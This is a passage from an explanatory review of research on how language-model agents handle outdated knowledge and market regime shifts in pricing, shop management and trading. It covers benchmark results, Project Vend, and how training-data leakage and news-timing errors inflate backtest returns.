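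Weaker models often changed their decisions when they received related news that didn't affect the best choice. Qwen3-235B kept only 41% of its decisions and the much smaller Ministral 8B kept 19%, while Claude kept all of its decisions in the same test. Qwen and Ministral both dropped every plan that was due to begin after the disruption ended. A pricing agent with the same fault would often change its prices in response to news that shouldn't affect them.

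These results come from cases with clear answers, because a restaurant either has power that evening or doesn't. But a home-buying company can't tell which pending purchases to cancel just by reading a report that mortgage rates have risen.

### Agents that set prices

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could price in a market that keeps changing. An agent sets prices for 100 periods and sees its sales and profit after each one. Customers' sensitivity to price follows a steady trend or a regular cycle, and the agent has to work out the pattern for itself. Its score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a share of the highest possible profit.

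Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview tracked the best price closely in 10 of 12 markets with a single product. GPT-5 was the second-best of the eight models in these markets but tracked the best price far less closely. The notes that the agents kept between periods suggest a reason. Gemini often estimated how fast the market was drifting or where it was in a cycle, while GPT-5 focused more on trying prices near the current one. Estimating drift matters because if the best price rises by 1 every period, an agent that charges last period's best price is always 1 too low.

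Newer models generally priced better. In the hardest version, with ten products, scores rose by about 18 percentage points for each year later a model was released. But every change in these markets follows a pattern, and the agent sees the results of each price before setting the next. In a regime shift, the change may follow no pattern, and the agent may have to set the next price before it sees the results of the last. An agent that is good at extending a trend could do worse when the trend stops, as a house-price model does when it assumes a boom will continue.

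In 2025, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs also tested an agent on real customers in Project Vend, where a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When employees became keen on metal cubes, the agent quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It could search the web, so its training cutoff wasn't to blame. It also kept charging $3 for a drink after a customer pointed out that employees could take the same drink free from a nearby fridge. The models in Merimi and colleagues' tests nearly always responded to decisive news, but they had been told to reconsider a specific decision, and the shop agent received no such instruction.

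In the second phase, Anthropic required the agent to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before giving a quote. Prices went up, delivery estimates became more realistic, and the shop's finances improved. Anthropic also switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking its stock and customers, so the checks can't account for all of the improvement. There is still a good case for requiring them, because a single search would have prevented the loss on the cubes.

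### Agents that trade

Financial markets offer a direct way to measure the cost of a stale decision. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. They recalculated the returns as if each agent had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a ceasefire or a recession, the delay cost about 2%. With stocks, a two-day delay made almost no difference, with returns 0.03% higher.

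Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents respond to current information. The Polymarket result supports this, but the stock result hardly does, because if delaying a decision by two days loses nothing, the decision may have had little value to begin with. Responding to current information also didn't guarantee good decisions, since 17 of the 21 agents lost money on Polymarket, and the worst lost 58%.

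All 21 agents made money on stocks, but share prices were rising at the time. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) calculates each agent's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth shares, would have earned. In 91 backtests of six models, covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, no alpha was statistically significant. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but in tests with two of the models they earned just as much without headlines.

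The agents did follow instructions well, though a person had to write them. When Wang added a rule to hold 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, compares agents with very simple bets at two moments when an agent might have a better chance, just before companies announce earnings and just after bad news has pushed a share down by 3% or more. Buying before all 598 announcements earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020, and no agent reliably beat that. An agent based on Google's Gemini bought after 96% of the 409 falls, and no agent's choices did better than buying after every fall.

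### Why backtests flatter an agent

A backtest runs an agent on past data to see how it would have done. If the test period comes before the model's training cutoff, the model's training data may include what happened next. Suppose an agent has to predict whether each of 100 stocks will rise or fall, and its training data included the answer for 40 of them. If it guesses half of the other 60 correctly, it scores 70%. On new data, the same agent would score 50%.

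This happens with real models. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. For periods after the model's February 2026 cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance.

The advantage also appeared in the earnings test. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, the same model predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. That gap is less convincing on its own, because if about 150 of the announcements came after the cutoff, chance alone would typically move the second figure by about 4 points. Profit changed more. When the Gemini-based agent could see company names, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff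 and lost 25.5 after it.

The obvious remedies don't reliably remove this advantage. Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on facts for which it had answered "I don't know", and it still got 75% right for the period before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% afterwards. Telling the model to answer as of an earlier date also fails. GPT-5 responded that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but when the researchers told it that the date was 31 December 2020, it "predicted" the price to the cent from four choices.

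Researchers have also built models using only text from before a fixed date, which should solve the problem. But the ones Qian and colleagues tested can't substitute for the models that firms use, because they were so small that they scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

This problem particularly affects tests of how an agent would handle a regime shift. The best-known shifts, including the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and the rate rises of 2022, all predate the training cutoffs of current models. An agent that buys shares in a replay of March 2020 may do so because its training data describe the recovery. Wang's benchmark can hide company names and dates, which makes a period harder to recognise, but an agent may still recognise a fall of a third in 23 trading days followed by a rapid recovery.

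Testing only on data from after the training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves a short record. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Wang had about nine months of data from one market, which was mostly rising. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a few months of results aren't enough to separate skill from luck. Such a short period may also not include a regime shift.

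Mistakes in the timing of news can inflate an agent's backtest results even when its model has memorised nothing. Wang tested a simple rule on data from 2026, buying after good earnings headlines and selling short after bad ones. The rule seemed to earn 32.0 basis points per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date. But many headlines came out after the market closed, so nobody could have traded on them at that day's closing price. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

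### Has stale knowledge cost anyone money?

Nobody seems to have published a case of a real financial loss traced to a language model's outdated knowledge. Project Vend lost real money, but that was because the agent didn't look up its costs. The trading studies measured returns on simulated portfolios.

The closest example is an error Llama 3.1 made in a test. Pęzik and colleagues asked it, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. Its answer relied on older, less protective American limits. The answer left out that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, and gave no warning that the model's information might be out of date. The question included no date or request for the latest rules, so even an agent with a search tool might not have checked.

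The lack of a documented loss is weak evidence that none has occurred. Firms rarely publish their pricing mistakes, and this kind is hard to identify afterwards. A price based on 2021 costs looks the same in a shop's accounts as any other price that was too low. To find the cause, the firm would need a record of which figures the agent used and whether each came from a search or its training data.
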